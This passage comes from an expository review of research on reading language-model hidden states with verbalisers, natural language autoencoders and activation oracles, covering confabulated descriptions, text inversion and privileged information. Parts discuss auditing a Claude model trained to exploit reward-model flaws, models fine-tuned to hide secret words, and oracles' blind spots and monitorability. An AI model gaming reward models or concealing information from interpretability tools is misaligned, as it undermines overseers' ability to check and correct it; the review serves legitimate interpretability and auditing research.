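These percentages count a prompt as a success if any of 6,400 descriptions named the right person (ten for each of 32 layers and 20 positions). On prompts where both versions succeeded, 4.26% of the trained version's descriptions named the person, compared with 0.38% of the untrained version's. Many of the states come from positions or layers where there is no reason to expect information about the person, so 4.26% understates how well the best states can be read. But someone who picked one state and asked for one description would still usually not get the name. Naming a person also conveys much less than giving the gist of a passage such as Marta's.

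### What success proves

Short training is weak evidence on its own that the ability was nearly present, though it is usually the first argument offered. Ten hours on one processor is negligible beside the training of an 8B model, and it seems too little to create a new skill from nothing. But a strong language model can also learn fairly quickly to read vectors that come from outside it. Pan and colleagues compare their method to visual instruction tuning, in which a language model learns to answer questions about images, and the success of that training doesn't show that the language model could already see.

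Pepper and colleagues' functions are stronger evidence, because they only shift and rescale vectors, which couldn't translate the output of an unrelated image encoder. Shifting and rescaling don't change the direction of the difference between any two vectors, so the model must already have used those directions in much the same way.

Results across layers also support a common format. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on states from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way up the target model. The oracles classified texts about equally well from states at 33% and 66%, depths not used in training, but did much worse with states from the bottom tenth. Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbaliser only on states from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, then added a concept to the target model's states at layer 12. The verbaliser reported the concept more often from the states of layer 12 or 18 than from those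 of layer 24, which would be unlikely if the middle layers used separate formats. This fits the finding of Sun and colleagues that the middle layers share a representation and the outer ones don't. It also supports, at least for the middle layers, the "unified representation" that Chen and colleagues proposed.

A deep state may get past the early layers partly because its vector is long. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues multiply the state by a large constant, close to the 75th percentile of the lengths found at its original layer and well above the length of a typical embedding. They tentatively suggest, as was already suggested for SelfIE, that a long vector changes little as it passes through the early layers. But they use these long vectors together with training, so length alone is probably not enough to make an untrained model's descriptions sensible.

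None of this shows that a model that can summarise passages can also summarise states. SelfIE relies on the prompt alone to get the model to treat the inserted vector as a passage. The starting phase of a natural language autoencoder teaches this directly, with hundreds of thousands of examples in Bazzani and Mossing's version. Each example trains the verbaliser to treat a vector in this position as standing for the text before it, and to describe that text. When such a verbaliser later summarises Marta's story from one state, this is good evidence that the state contained the story and that the network could extract it, but not that the model would have done the same without this training.

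Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows that the training task can strongly affect how a verbaliser interprets a vector. They trained copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce up to 50 tokens preceding a state, then trained them to answer questions with the LatentQA data. These models often performed as well as ones that had started as an autoencoder's verbaliser, and they took less compute to train. On one test, however, the copies that had seen two or three million sequences in the first stage ignored the question and tried to write out the preceding tokens, as they had first been trained to do. The autoencoder's verbaliser had similarly learned to treat a vector as text to describe.

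The same experiment suggests that summaries have no special role in learning to read states. Extra reinforcement learning on the autoencoder didn't steadily improve the question-answering models made from it, and the checkpoint from the starting phase sometimes gave the best result. Copying text, describing it and answering questions about it all seem to develop a similar skill.

A control from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could show how much of the starting phase is real reading. They fine-tuned verbalisers on correct summaries and on summaries assigned to the wrong states. A verbaliser trained on the wrong summaries can learn their style and usual subjects but can get nothing useful from the vector, so the difference in final loss estimates how much the state contributes. They used the control only to choose the constant that scales the vector, and they note that this constant can affect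 the comparison.

A direct test of the inference in SelfIE would train a model to read hidden states through tasks that involve no summaries, then ask it for a summary. The activation oracles come close, since none of their three data sets consists of summaries. Karvonen and colleagues gave them the difference between the states of a fine-tuned model and those of the original, and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent could typically use the answers to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, although it could also question the models themselves. Identifying the subject also falls short of giving the gist. Still, the result fits a weaker version of the inference, in which a model's ability to describe text carries over to hidden states only after the model has learned to accept them as input.

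A trained verbaliser's failures are also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in a state and whether an oracle can put it into words, and examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If a verbaliser left out Marta's brother, the state might not represent him, or the verbaliser might never have learned to report him.

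## Telling what the hidden state supplies from what the model adds

Premise 4 is that the inserted hidden state accounts for the words of a description. Chen and colleagues' example, "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", could come from a state that represented the whole sentence or only the mountain.

### A score for each word

To separate these possibilities, Chen and colleagues compute the probability of each word twice, once with the hidden state inserted and once with the placeholder left as it was. The words written so far are the same both times. The relevancy score is the difference:

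$$\mathrm{rel}(t_i) = P\left(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h\right) - P\left(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}\right)$$

Here *I* is the interpretation prompt, *h* the inserted state and *t* the words of the description. A score near 1 means that the word depended almost entirely on the state, and a score near 0 means that the model was about as likely to write it anyway. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Word | Probability with the state | Probability without it | Score |
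|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.599 |
| Everest | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| popular | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| tourist | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| attraction | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The scores suggest that the mountain came from the state and the tourism from the model. But "Everest" scores only 0.27, although the state is the reason the model didn't write "Mount Fuji". A word's score can't exceed one minus its probability without the state. "Everest" is likely after "Mount" even without the state, so its score can't exceed 0.30.

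Treating the name as a unit solves this. "Mount Everest" has a probability of 0.60 × 0.97 = 0.582 with the state and 0.0007 without it, so it scores 0.58. But somebody then has to decide which words belong together. Long units also don't work, because any particular long sequence of words is improbable. The whole seven-word sentence would score only about 0.003.

A word can also score low even when the state represents the idea behind it. If the state came from an article about tourism in Nepal, "tourist" would still score close to zero, because the model would have written it without the state. The score measures only whether the word depended on the state.

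A word can score high and still be wrong. One model, describing a text about a New Zealand coin, wrote about the dirham, and the inserted state may well have made "dirham" more probable. The score also doesn't show that this particular state was needed, because it compares the state with an ordinary placeholder. Any vector from a deep layer might have had the same effect.

### Inserting a different vector

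An experimenter can test this last possibility by keeping the prompt and inserting a different vector. A random vector of the same length shows what the model writes when the vector has no content, but random vectors are unlike anything the model computes. The model may respond with nonsense, which would make any real state look informative by comparison. The average of many states is more realistic and keeps whatever most texts have in common. A state from another passage is fully realistic, and if the model gives the same description for it, we learn nothing about the original passage from that description.

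*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a control that uses states from other models. The verbaliser described how fine-tuned models, each with its own target word, differed from the original. The experimenters counted how often each word appeared in the descriptions of every model. Most words rarely appeared in descriptions of models with a different target, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of them. Many of the apparent successes with the "book" model would therefore have happened anyway.

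The other passage should be similar to the original. If a description of Marta's story fits it better than it fits a recipe, the verbaliser may have picked up only that the text was a story. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used 658 pairs of closely related texts that require opposite answers to a question. Their illustration is "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question of who lent it. A separate language model, the judge, sees only a description and gives each answer a probability. They then compare the probability of the correct answer *y* when the judge has the right description and when it has the description of the other text:

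$$\log \frac{p\left(y \mid z_{\text{matched}}\right)}{p\left(y \mid z_{\text{other}}\right)}$$

A description that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero, because it fits both texts equally well. For natural language autoencoders trained on three open models, this measure was about 0.6 to 1.1 after the starting phase and 1.2 to 2.4 after a few hundred rounds of reinforcement learning. This means that the right description typically made the correct answer two or three times as probable as the other description did at first, and three to eleven times as probable later.

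The verbalisers were therefore extracting information specific to each text, which supports premise 4 for trained verbalisers. But part of the increase may come from the mismatched descriptions. If these become more definite, they mislead the judge more, and the ratio rises even when the right description is no more helpful, so Lek and colleagues report the two effects separately.

### How many claims are false

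A description can be specific to its text and still contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary prose, then had a smaller Claude model split each description into claims and check them against the text. 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or work and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations.

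Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and place little weight on single details.

They also generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Claims that appeared several times were more likely to be true. This makes sense if neighbouring states share much of their content while the verbaliser's inventions vary. But a verbaliser that tends to mention books regardless of the text would also do so at several tokens in a row.

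In another test, they deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The results for individual claims were too noisy for the reconstructor to serve as a reliable fact-checker.

Lek and colleagues found even more errors in the descriptions from the four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. These figures probably overstate how many claims were false, because the descriptions also predict what will come next, and even a good prediction may lack support in the text so far. A language model judged the claims, and the two teams used different judges and texts.

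A judge given only one of these same descriptions could still pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. This may require knowing little more than the text's subject and last few words, so the judge can do well even if most of the description's details are wrong.

The two teams disagree about whether training makes the errors more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Both changed during training, so the correlations alone don't show that better reconstruction causes the errors.

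### Starting from false descriptions

Another experiment, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested how much reconstruction depends on the descriptions being true. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One began with Claude's usual summaries, and the other began with statements that Claude was told to make related to the text but false. Claude mostly complied, writing, for example, that the craft in an advertisement about Latin American textile art came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, and partly true claims received partial credit.

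| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the starting phase | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the starting phase | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that began with false summaries reconstructed the states almost as well, although more than 99% of its claims were still false. Reinforcement learning made its descriptions very slightly more accurate and the other autoencoder's less accurate.

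Reinforcement learning did remove text that served no purpose. In a separate run, the experimenters ended every starting summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser dropped it within the first 100 of 780 rounds. Because the sentence was the same for every state, it used some of the 150 tokens allowed without giving the reconstructor any information. False claims that vary with the state can give the reconstructor information, and these claims survived the training.

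One of the experimenters' two explanations for the high FVE is that a few true statements account for most of it. Even when Claude was supposed to make everything up, it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the verbaliser learned to do the same. In a side experiment, the experimenters kept only the final paragraph of each starting summary, which deals with the last token, and the FVE still reached 0.67. This fits the earlier result from Bazzani and Mossing, who got a fairly good reconstruction from the last words of the source text alone.

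The other explanation, which could also be right, is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude's false claims depend on the text, the reconstructor can learn which claims go with which states. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "Portugal" whenever a text was about Peru. The reconstructor would learn to turn "Portugal" into a Peru state, and the false word would work as well as the true one.

The experiment used one fairly small, dated model and 20,000 documents, compared with the 100,000 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than either of these, despite its lower FVE of about 0.61. A larger model might therefore depend less on false claims, but the comparison also shows that FVE is a poor guide to how much of a description is true.

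### Why reconstruction doesn't reward truth

Training compares the rebuilt vector with the original but never checks the description against the facts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that a false clause will score as well as a true one if its wording leads the reconstructor to nearly the same vector. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits 1,517 claims from an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and separates the question of whether the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording from the question of whether the claim is true.

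False details can be especially useful to the reconstructor. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment on 400 descriptions. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while replacing topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. The reconstructor therefore relied most on the kind of detail that is most often false. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king still gives a good indication of the period, the country and the kind of text, in fewer words than an accurate description of the theme would need.

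Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor can tell a true description from a false one. If *R* is the reconstructor, *c* a candidate description and *h* the hidden state, the candidate's score is

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \cos\left(R(c), h\right)$$

The score compares the direction of the rebuilt vector with that of the original. Across 40 conversations, the verbaliser's description of each conversation scored higher than descriptions of eight others in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the description, for example from trademark to copyright, while leaving at least 96% of the wording intact. The unaltered description scored higher only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 cases, which is consistent with guessing at 50%.

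The likely reason is that the two descriptions are almost the same text, so a reconstructor for which small changes in wording produce small changes in the vector will turn them into almost the same vector. Descriptions of different conversations, by contrast, differ in many places. Denamganaï rules out a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor, since having another model paraphrase the descriptions hardly changed the result.

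The test assumes that the verbaliser's original description is true. But Lek and colleagues found that nearly 93% of claims from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B were false or unsupported, and Denamganaï's verbaliser is based on the same model. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the original. The result shows that the reconstructor hardly responds when one claim changes, but is weaker evidence about how well the reconstructor recognises true claims.

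Reconstruction can also fail to reward a statement that is both true and informative. Lek and colleagues show that if all vectors have length one, the lowest average error possible with a description *z* is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H - u \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where *H* is the hidden state, *u* the reconstructor's guess, and μ(*z*) the average of the states that fit the description. Imagine that a state can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the lowest possible error is 2, exactly what it would be with no description at all. The verbaliser gets no reward for this useful piece of information.

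Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a version of the state with random noise added and has it remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy vector lies about halfway between "right" and "up", the description "left or right" settles the matter and now earns a reward. On three models, this training kept most of the gains in usefulness and produced fewer unsupported claims:

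| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual training | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The reward still doesn't check claims against the text, and most claims remain unsupported. Lek and colleagues also caution that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new reward.

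### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

Activation oracles answer questions, and the question can suggest a made-up answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why a model had responded in a certain way to a query about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They consider such errors harder to spot than those in an autoencoder's descriptions, because the oracle builds its answer around the question. Simple rewordings of the question also changed their oracles' test scores by about 10%. Bauer and colleagues list vagueness as another common fault.

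An oracle would still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to trust. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether it does, using a guessing game from Karvonen and colleagues. The game has 20 target models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a different word without writing it. The oracle received states from ten tokens of the target model's prompt and had to name the word. With 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, this gave 6,000 trials per oracle for each method.

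The game is a good test of premise 4 because the word never appears in the text. Without the hidden states, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it couldn't be right more than 5% of the time.

Torrielli and colleagues compared several measures of confidence. One was simply to ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. Another was to ask the original question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came up:

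$$c = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i = \text{the most common answer}\right]$$

They also tried giving the oracle all 20 words and choosing the one it assigned the highest probability. The table's last two columns show how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance level.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, choice of 20 words | Right answer ranked higher, by agreement | Right answer ranked higher, by stated number |
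|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 83% | 52% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 85% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 72% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 89% | 53% |

The models' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. In one pair of answers about the hidden word "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both the right answer and the wrong one, whereas repeated sampling gave 75% agreement on the right answer and 10% on the wrong one.

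A confidence measure can rank answers well and still give misleading percentages. It is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. When confidence is measured by agreement between sampled answers, calibration depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. With Qwen3-8B, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 33 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, where the samples agreed too often, and by 6 points at 1.0. Torrielli and colleagues found that five hidden words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature.

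When the oracles answered freely, most of their mistakes were words such as "secret", "password" or "yes", often copied from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, the same oracle picked the right word from the list. So the state had supplied the information, but the oracle's habits in writing an answer had kept it out of the free answer. This supports the earlier explanation of why untrained models could do well on a forced choice and still write a poor summary.

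The experimenter can only list candidates if they already have some idea of the answer, and the oracle has to choose one even if none is correct. Checking whether answers agree doesn't require a list, but it doesn't show where an answer came from. Twenty identical answers could reflect a habit of the model, so the experimenter should also check how often the same answer comes up when the state is from an unrelated passage.

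### Content that an oracle learns to leave out

The choice of training data can also affect which parts of a state an oracle reports. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes a similar guessing game with five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). The experimenters fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one word each, then trained oracles on the states of these copies and another on the states of the original model. Training an oracle on the "leaf" copy made it worse at finding "leaf".

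| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy that hid a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy that hid the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for copies that gave helpful hints and were fine-tuned only on the game. When the copies had learned to refuse, every oracle did worse, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

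The oracle's own hidden states still contained the word, since a probe on them identified it far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. When the experimenters removed the oracle's training changes from layers 18 to 23, the correct word became much more probable again, so those changes seem to have kept it out of the answer. In another test, the target model hid both "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

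One possible explanation is that the "leaf" oracle learned to ignore traces of the word, because every state in its training carried some trace and the correct answers never depended on it. The experiments don't establish this, and they cover one model and five words under artificial conditions. A more general autoencoder or oracle might not have such blind spots.

Repeated sampling may not reveal what an oracle consistently misses, because the oracles were often confident in the wrong word. If an oracle leaves the brother out of 20 summaries of Marta's story, the state may still represent him. A probe or an oracle trained on other data would be a better check.

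### Checking a summary

Suppose a verbaliser describes the state at Marta's final full stop as "a man uses a key hidden by his sister to enter through the garden gate". A reader who has the passage can see that it has no gate. The man and the key are correct, but the verbaliser might have guessed either from the other.

The most direct test is to change the passage. If Marta's cousin Ruth finds the key instead, the description of the new state should mention a woman. If it still mentions a man, that detail probably didn't come from the state. The reader can change the key and the way in similarly. Generating several descriptions for each version helps distinguish the effect of a change from ordinary variation. Comparing descriptions from the last few tokens can also help, though the states before "brother" can't contain information about him.

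When a description concerns what the model is planning or assuming, the passage can't confirm it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of these claims by changing the target model's states. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, and the description of its state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit and its rhymes with a mouse and suitable rhymes, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state:

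$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)}{\lVert R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z) \rVert}$$

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". However, only about half the attempts succeeded, and some of the lines were odd.

This might only show that the added vector makes the word "mouse" more likely. Another test therefore used an edit that didn't name the desired output. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. The reward in the description thus corresponded to something that influenced the model's choice. However, the model's behaviour in this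 test was fragile, and the setup didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

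## Whether the summary describes the passage or the model

Premise 5 is that a description reports the model's own representation and not only its input. A correct summary of Marta's passage can't establish this if the model has understood the text, but if the model misread it, its representation would differ from the passage. For example, if the model took "it" in the second sentence to mean the pot, a summary of its state should say the brother found a pot, while a summary of the passage should say he found a key.

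### Privileged information

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* illustrates the problem with a person called Alice. The target model reads a text that mentions her, and the verbaliser has to name her country from the target model's hidden states. The target model may know the country from its training and have added it to the states while reading her name, in which case the verbaliser reports something about the target model. But the verbaliser could also answer correctly if the states contain little more than her name, by recovering the name and using its own knowledge of Alice.

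The paper calls information privileged if an observer can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not from outside, for example by prompting the model. Denamganaï draws a similar line with sets. Let $A_h(h)$ be the accounts that the hidden states *h* support, and $A_{\text{input}}(\pi)$ the accounts that the input to the run π supports. Someone who reads the states can do better than someone who reads the transcript only within

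$$A_h(h) \setminus A_{\text{input}}(\pi)$$

which contains the accounts that the states support and the input doesn't. A secret that fine-tuning has put into the model's weights belongs there.

Whether a fact is privileged also depends on what the outside observer is allowed to do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a fact about a model that an observer can't learn from a single context but can estimate by sampling the model's choices. Alice's country could be similar, because an observer wouldn't need the hidden states to learn it if the target model would name it when asked. Most experiments therefore use a looser standard, which requires only that the fact be missing from the text the target model was reading.

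### A reader with only the text

The experimenters first checked whether earlier tests of verbalisers required hidden states at all. They used the six kinds of fact described earlier, such as the currency of a country or the sport an athlete plays. A model received the source text followed by the question, both in ordinary words. They compared its answers with those of Patchscopes and of a verbaliser trained on the LatentQA data, which received the states of every token at one layer. The same model played all the parts, and an answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are the averages:

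| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Source text only | 64% | 68% |
| States, after training | 64% | 61% |
| States, with Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

The results behind the average differ between questions. With Llama, the trained verbaliser was significantly better than the text-only reader at naming an athlete's sport (84% to 76%) and position (66% to 59%), and significantly worse at naming the country a food comes from (45% to 58%). Its advantage on athletes could come from its answering style, since a model that hasn't been trained to give short answers may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the right word.

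Both copies of Llama know that the United States uses the dollar, and the experiment doesn't show which copy's knowledge produced the answer. The text-only baseline therefore doesn't show that verbalisers ignore what the target model knows. But a score that a text-only reader can match is no evidence for premise 5. The experimenters conclude that such tests can show only whether the target model has removed information about its input, not whether it has added any. Much of the evidence from Ghandeharioun and colleagues on extracting facts has this limitation.

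Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in the five tests they used to track their autoencoders during training. They expect that a language model given the full input would score highly on all five, so they use the tests to compare autoencoders with one another, not to show that autoencoders reveal more than the text does.

### Rebuilding the text from the states

A verbaliser doesn't have the text, so to give the same answers as a reader with only the text, it must recover enough of the text from the hidden states. To test whether the states allow this, the experimenters trained separate models to reconstruct a text from its hidden states, using 8.8 million passages from the public data set MS MARCO. They applied these models to Llama's states from layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama that had no access to the states.

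With all the states of the layer, this two-step procedure was right 64% of the time on average, compared with 61% for the trained verbaliser reading the same layer. Reconstructions from a single state were much less accurate, but the better of two reconstruction models still led to correct answers about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for Patchscopes with a single insertion layer and 38% for Patchscopes with all insertion layers.

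Text inversion, in which a verbaliser in effect rebuilds the input and then answers from the rebuilt text, is therefore a rival explanation for the verbaliser's success. The experiment shows that the states contain enough of the text for this to work, but not that verbalisers do it. A reconstruction could also include something the target model had added, though the experimenters think this unlikely because they trained the reconstruction models to reproduce the input exactly.

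The single-state result supports premise 2, since we can recover a useful part of the text from even one vector. It also counts against premise 5, because the more of the passage a state contains, the less we can learn about anything else in the model from a good summary of that state.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) deliberately uses the process that the rival explanation describes. One model reconstructs a text from the state at the final token without seeing any question, so the question can't influence the reconstruction. A separate model then answers questions from that text alone, and a user can inspect the text behind each answer. However, the method can convey the target model's own knowledge only if the reconstruction happens to include it.

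Bauer and colleagues call text inversion "a major frustration" in evaluating activation oracles and suspect the LatentQA questions encourage little else. For their own training data, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The oracle has to answer from the hidden states of the first part, so it can't find the answer by recovering neighbouring words. However, a model that reads the first part as text might also guess how the reasoning continues, so this kind of test still needs a comparison with such a model.

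Training can also push an autoencoder's verbaliser to reproduce the input, since copied text would help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the source. Many sources are too long to copy in full, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens. But a description can still be a condensed account of the input, which is what a text-only reader would write.

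### Invented people

The experimenters needed facts that only the target model had learned, so that they could separate its knowledge from the verbaliser's. They built PersonaQA, a collection of biographies and interviews about invented people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The experimenters fine-tuned the target model on these texts and then asked the verbaliser about the people.

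In one version of PersonaQA, the facts fit each name's associations, so a person's country is one where the name is common. A second version shuffles the facts among the people. In the third, PersonaQA-Fantasy, both the names and the facts are made up. The table gives Llama's averages over the six questions.

| Version | Question only, no states | Patchscopes | Trained verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
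| Facts fit the names | 15.2% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Facts shuffled | 1.2% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time in the first version and 3% of the time after the shuffle, although the target model had learned the shuffled facts in the same way. Without the second result, the first would look like successful reading of the target model's knowledge. Patchscopes kept some of its score after the shuffle, mostly on sports and board games, where repeated guessing can account for most of the remaining score.

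When the verbaliser read states from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It apparently recovered the name, or the kind of name, and inferred the answer from that.

The zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy are hard to interpret. The experimenters confirmed that the target model had learned the facts, so a failure to learn them doesn't explain the scores. But to name a made-up country, the verbaliser would have to spell a word it had never seen, which is much harder than recognising Brazil. The facts may also be in the target model's weights but not in its hidden states, in which case even a perfect verbaliser couldn't report them. A model can retrieve a person's favourite drink when a question requires it without including the drink in its representation of the person's name.

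### When the verbaliser knows the answers

The experimenters next taught the verbaliser the same kind of facts. They expanded PersonaQA-Fantasy to 200 people, limited each attribute to at most ten values, and trained the verbaliser on the biographies before training it on LatentQA. In the reverse case, only the verbaliser had learned the facts, and the target model was an ordinary Llama.

| Who had learned the facts | Patchscopes | Trained verbaliser |
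|---|---|---|
| Target model only (earlier version) | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 35% | 24% |
| Verbaliser only | 37% | 27% |

The verbaliser did slightly better when the target model had not learned the facts, though it should have failed if it were faithfully translating the target model's states. Its answers seem to have depended on its own training, not on whether the target model had learned the facts. In the Alice example, the verbaliser would name the country its own training linked to her, whatever the target model had learned.

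Guessing complicates this conclusion. With ten possible answers, a random guess is right 10% of the time, and if some answers are more common, guesses that favour them are right more often. Patchscopes also had 32 attempts at each question. A verbaliser that had learned only the list of made-up countries, not who came from where, could therefore score well above zero. A probe trained directly on the target model's states reached only 25%, so these states may have contained little for any method to find. The experiment gives good evidence that the target model's knowledge contributed little, but weaker evidence that the verbaliser recognised each person and recalled the right facts.

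The same problem arises when researchers audit a model with an autoencoder that begins as a copy of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. This version of Haiku was trained on texts that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of those flaws. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to the flaws and sometimes named the study, even though its own training data never mentioned the study. An auditing agent using these descriptions could work out why the model misbehaved.

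However, the verbaliser's weights came from the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, but one of their results suggests that the states still mattered. Descriptions of states from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while descriptions from two-thirds of the way up didn't. The verbalisers for the two layers presumably started with the same knowledge, so knowledge alone can't explain the difference. Earlier work had also found the concept near the middle of this model but not later.

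### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on their own version of PersonaQA, because the original wasn't public. It has 100 people with shuffled facts and 500 biographies and interviews for each person. The fine-tuned target model was given only "My name is" followed by a name. The oracle received all the states from this text and a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?" It was trained on states from the model before fine-tuning and never on the biographies, so it couldn't have learned the answers in training.

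On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, although the oracles for that model scored about the same whatever data they were trained on. Karvonen and colleagues also tested questions with two possible answers, on which the oracles clearly beat untrained copies for all four models.

Some of the rise from 5% to 14% might come from better guessing. Training teaches an oracle to give short, sensible answers, and an oracle that always names a popular sport will sometimes be right. The untrained copy may have scored lower just because it answered in the wrong form. A stricter test would also give the trained oracle hidden states from the original model, which had no information about these people, and count only the improvement over its accuracy on those states.

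A score of 14% may also be closer to the maximum than it sounds. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't train a probe to estimate how much the states contained, because many answers applied to only three to five people. On the related data set where a probe could be trained, it averaged 25%. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the states may not encode the facts robustly. If so, a low score reflects the target model's limits as much as the oracle's.

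The 80% figure also shows how loose the standard is. Anyone could learn most of these facts by asking the target model, so they aren't privileged in the strict sense.

Secrets that a model will not state are a stricter test. In the game where models hint at a secret word, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Gemma-2-9B named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The word is not in the target model's prompt or its fine-tuning data, so the oracle couldn't get the answer by recovering the prompt.

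Even here, an outside observer who plays the game for a few rounds may guess the word from the hints. The best method without access to the states was to have the model continue a text that begins "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this kind of method on only two of three secret-keeping tasks.

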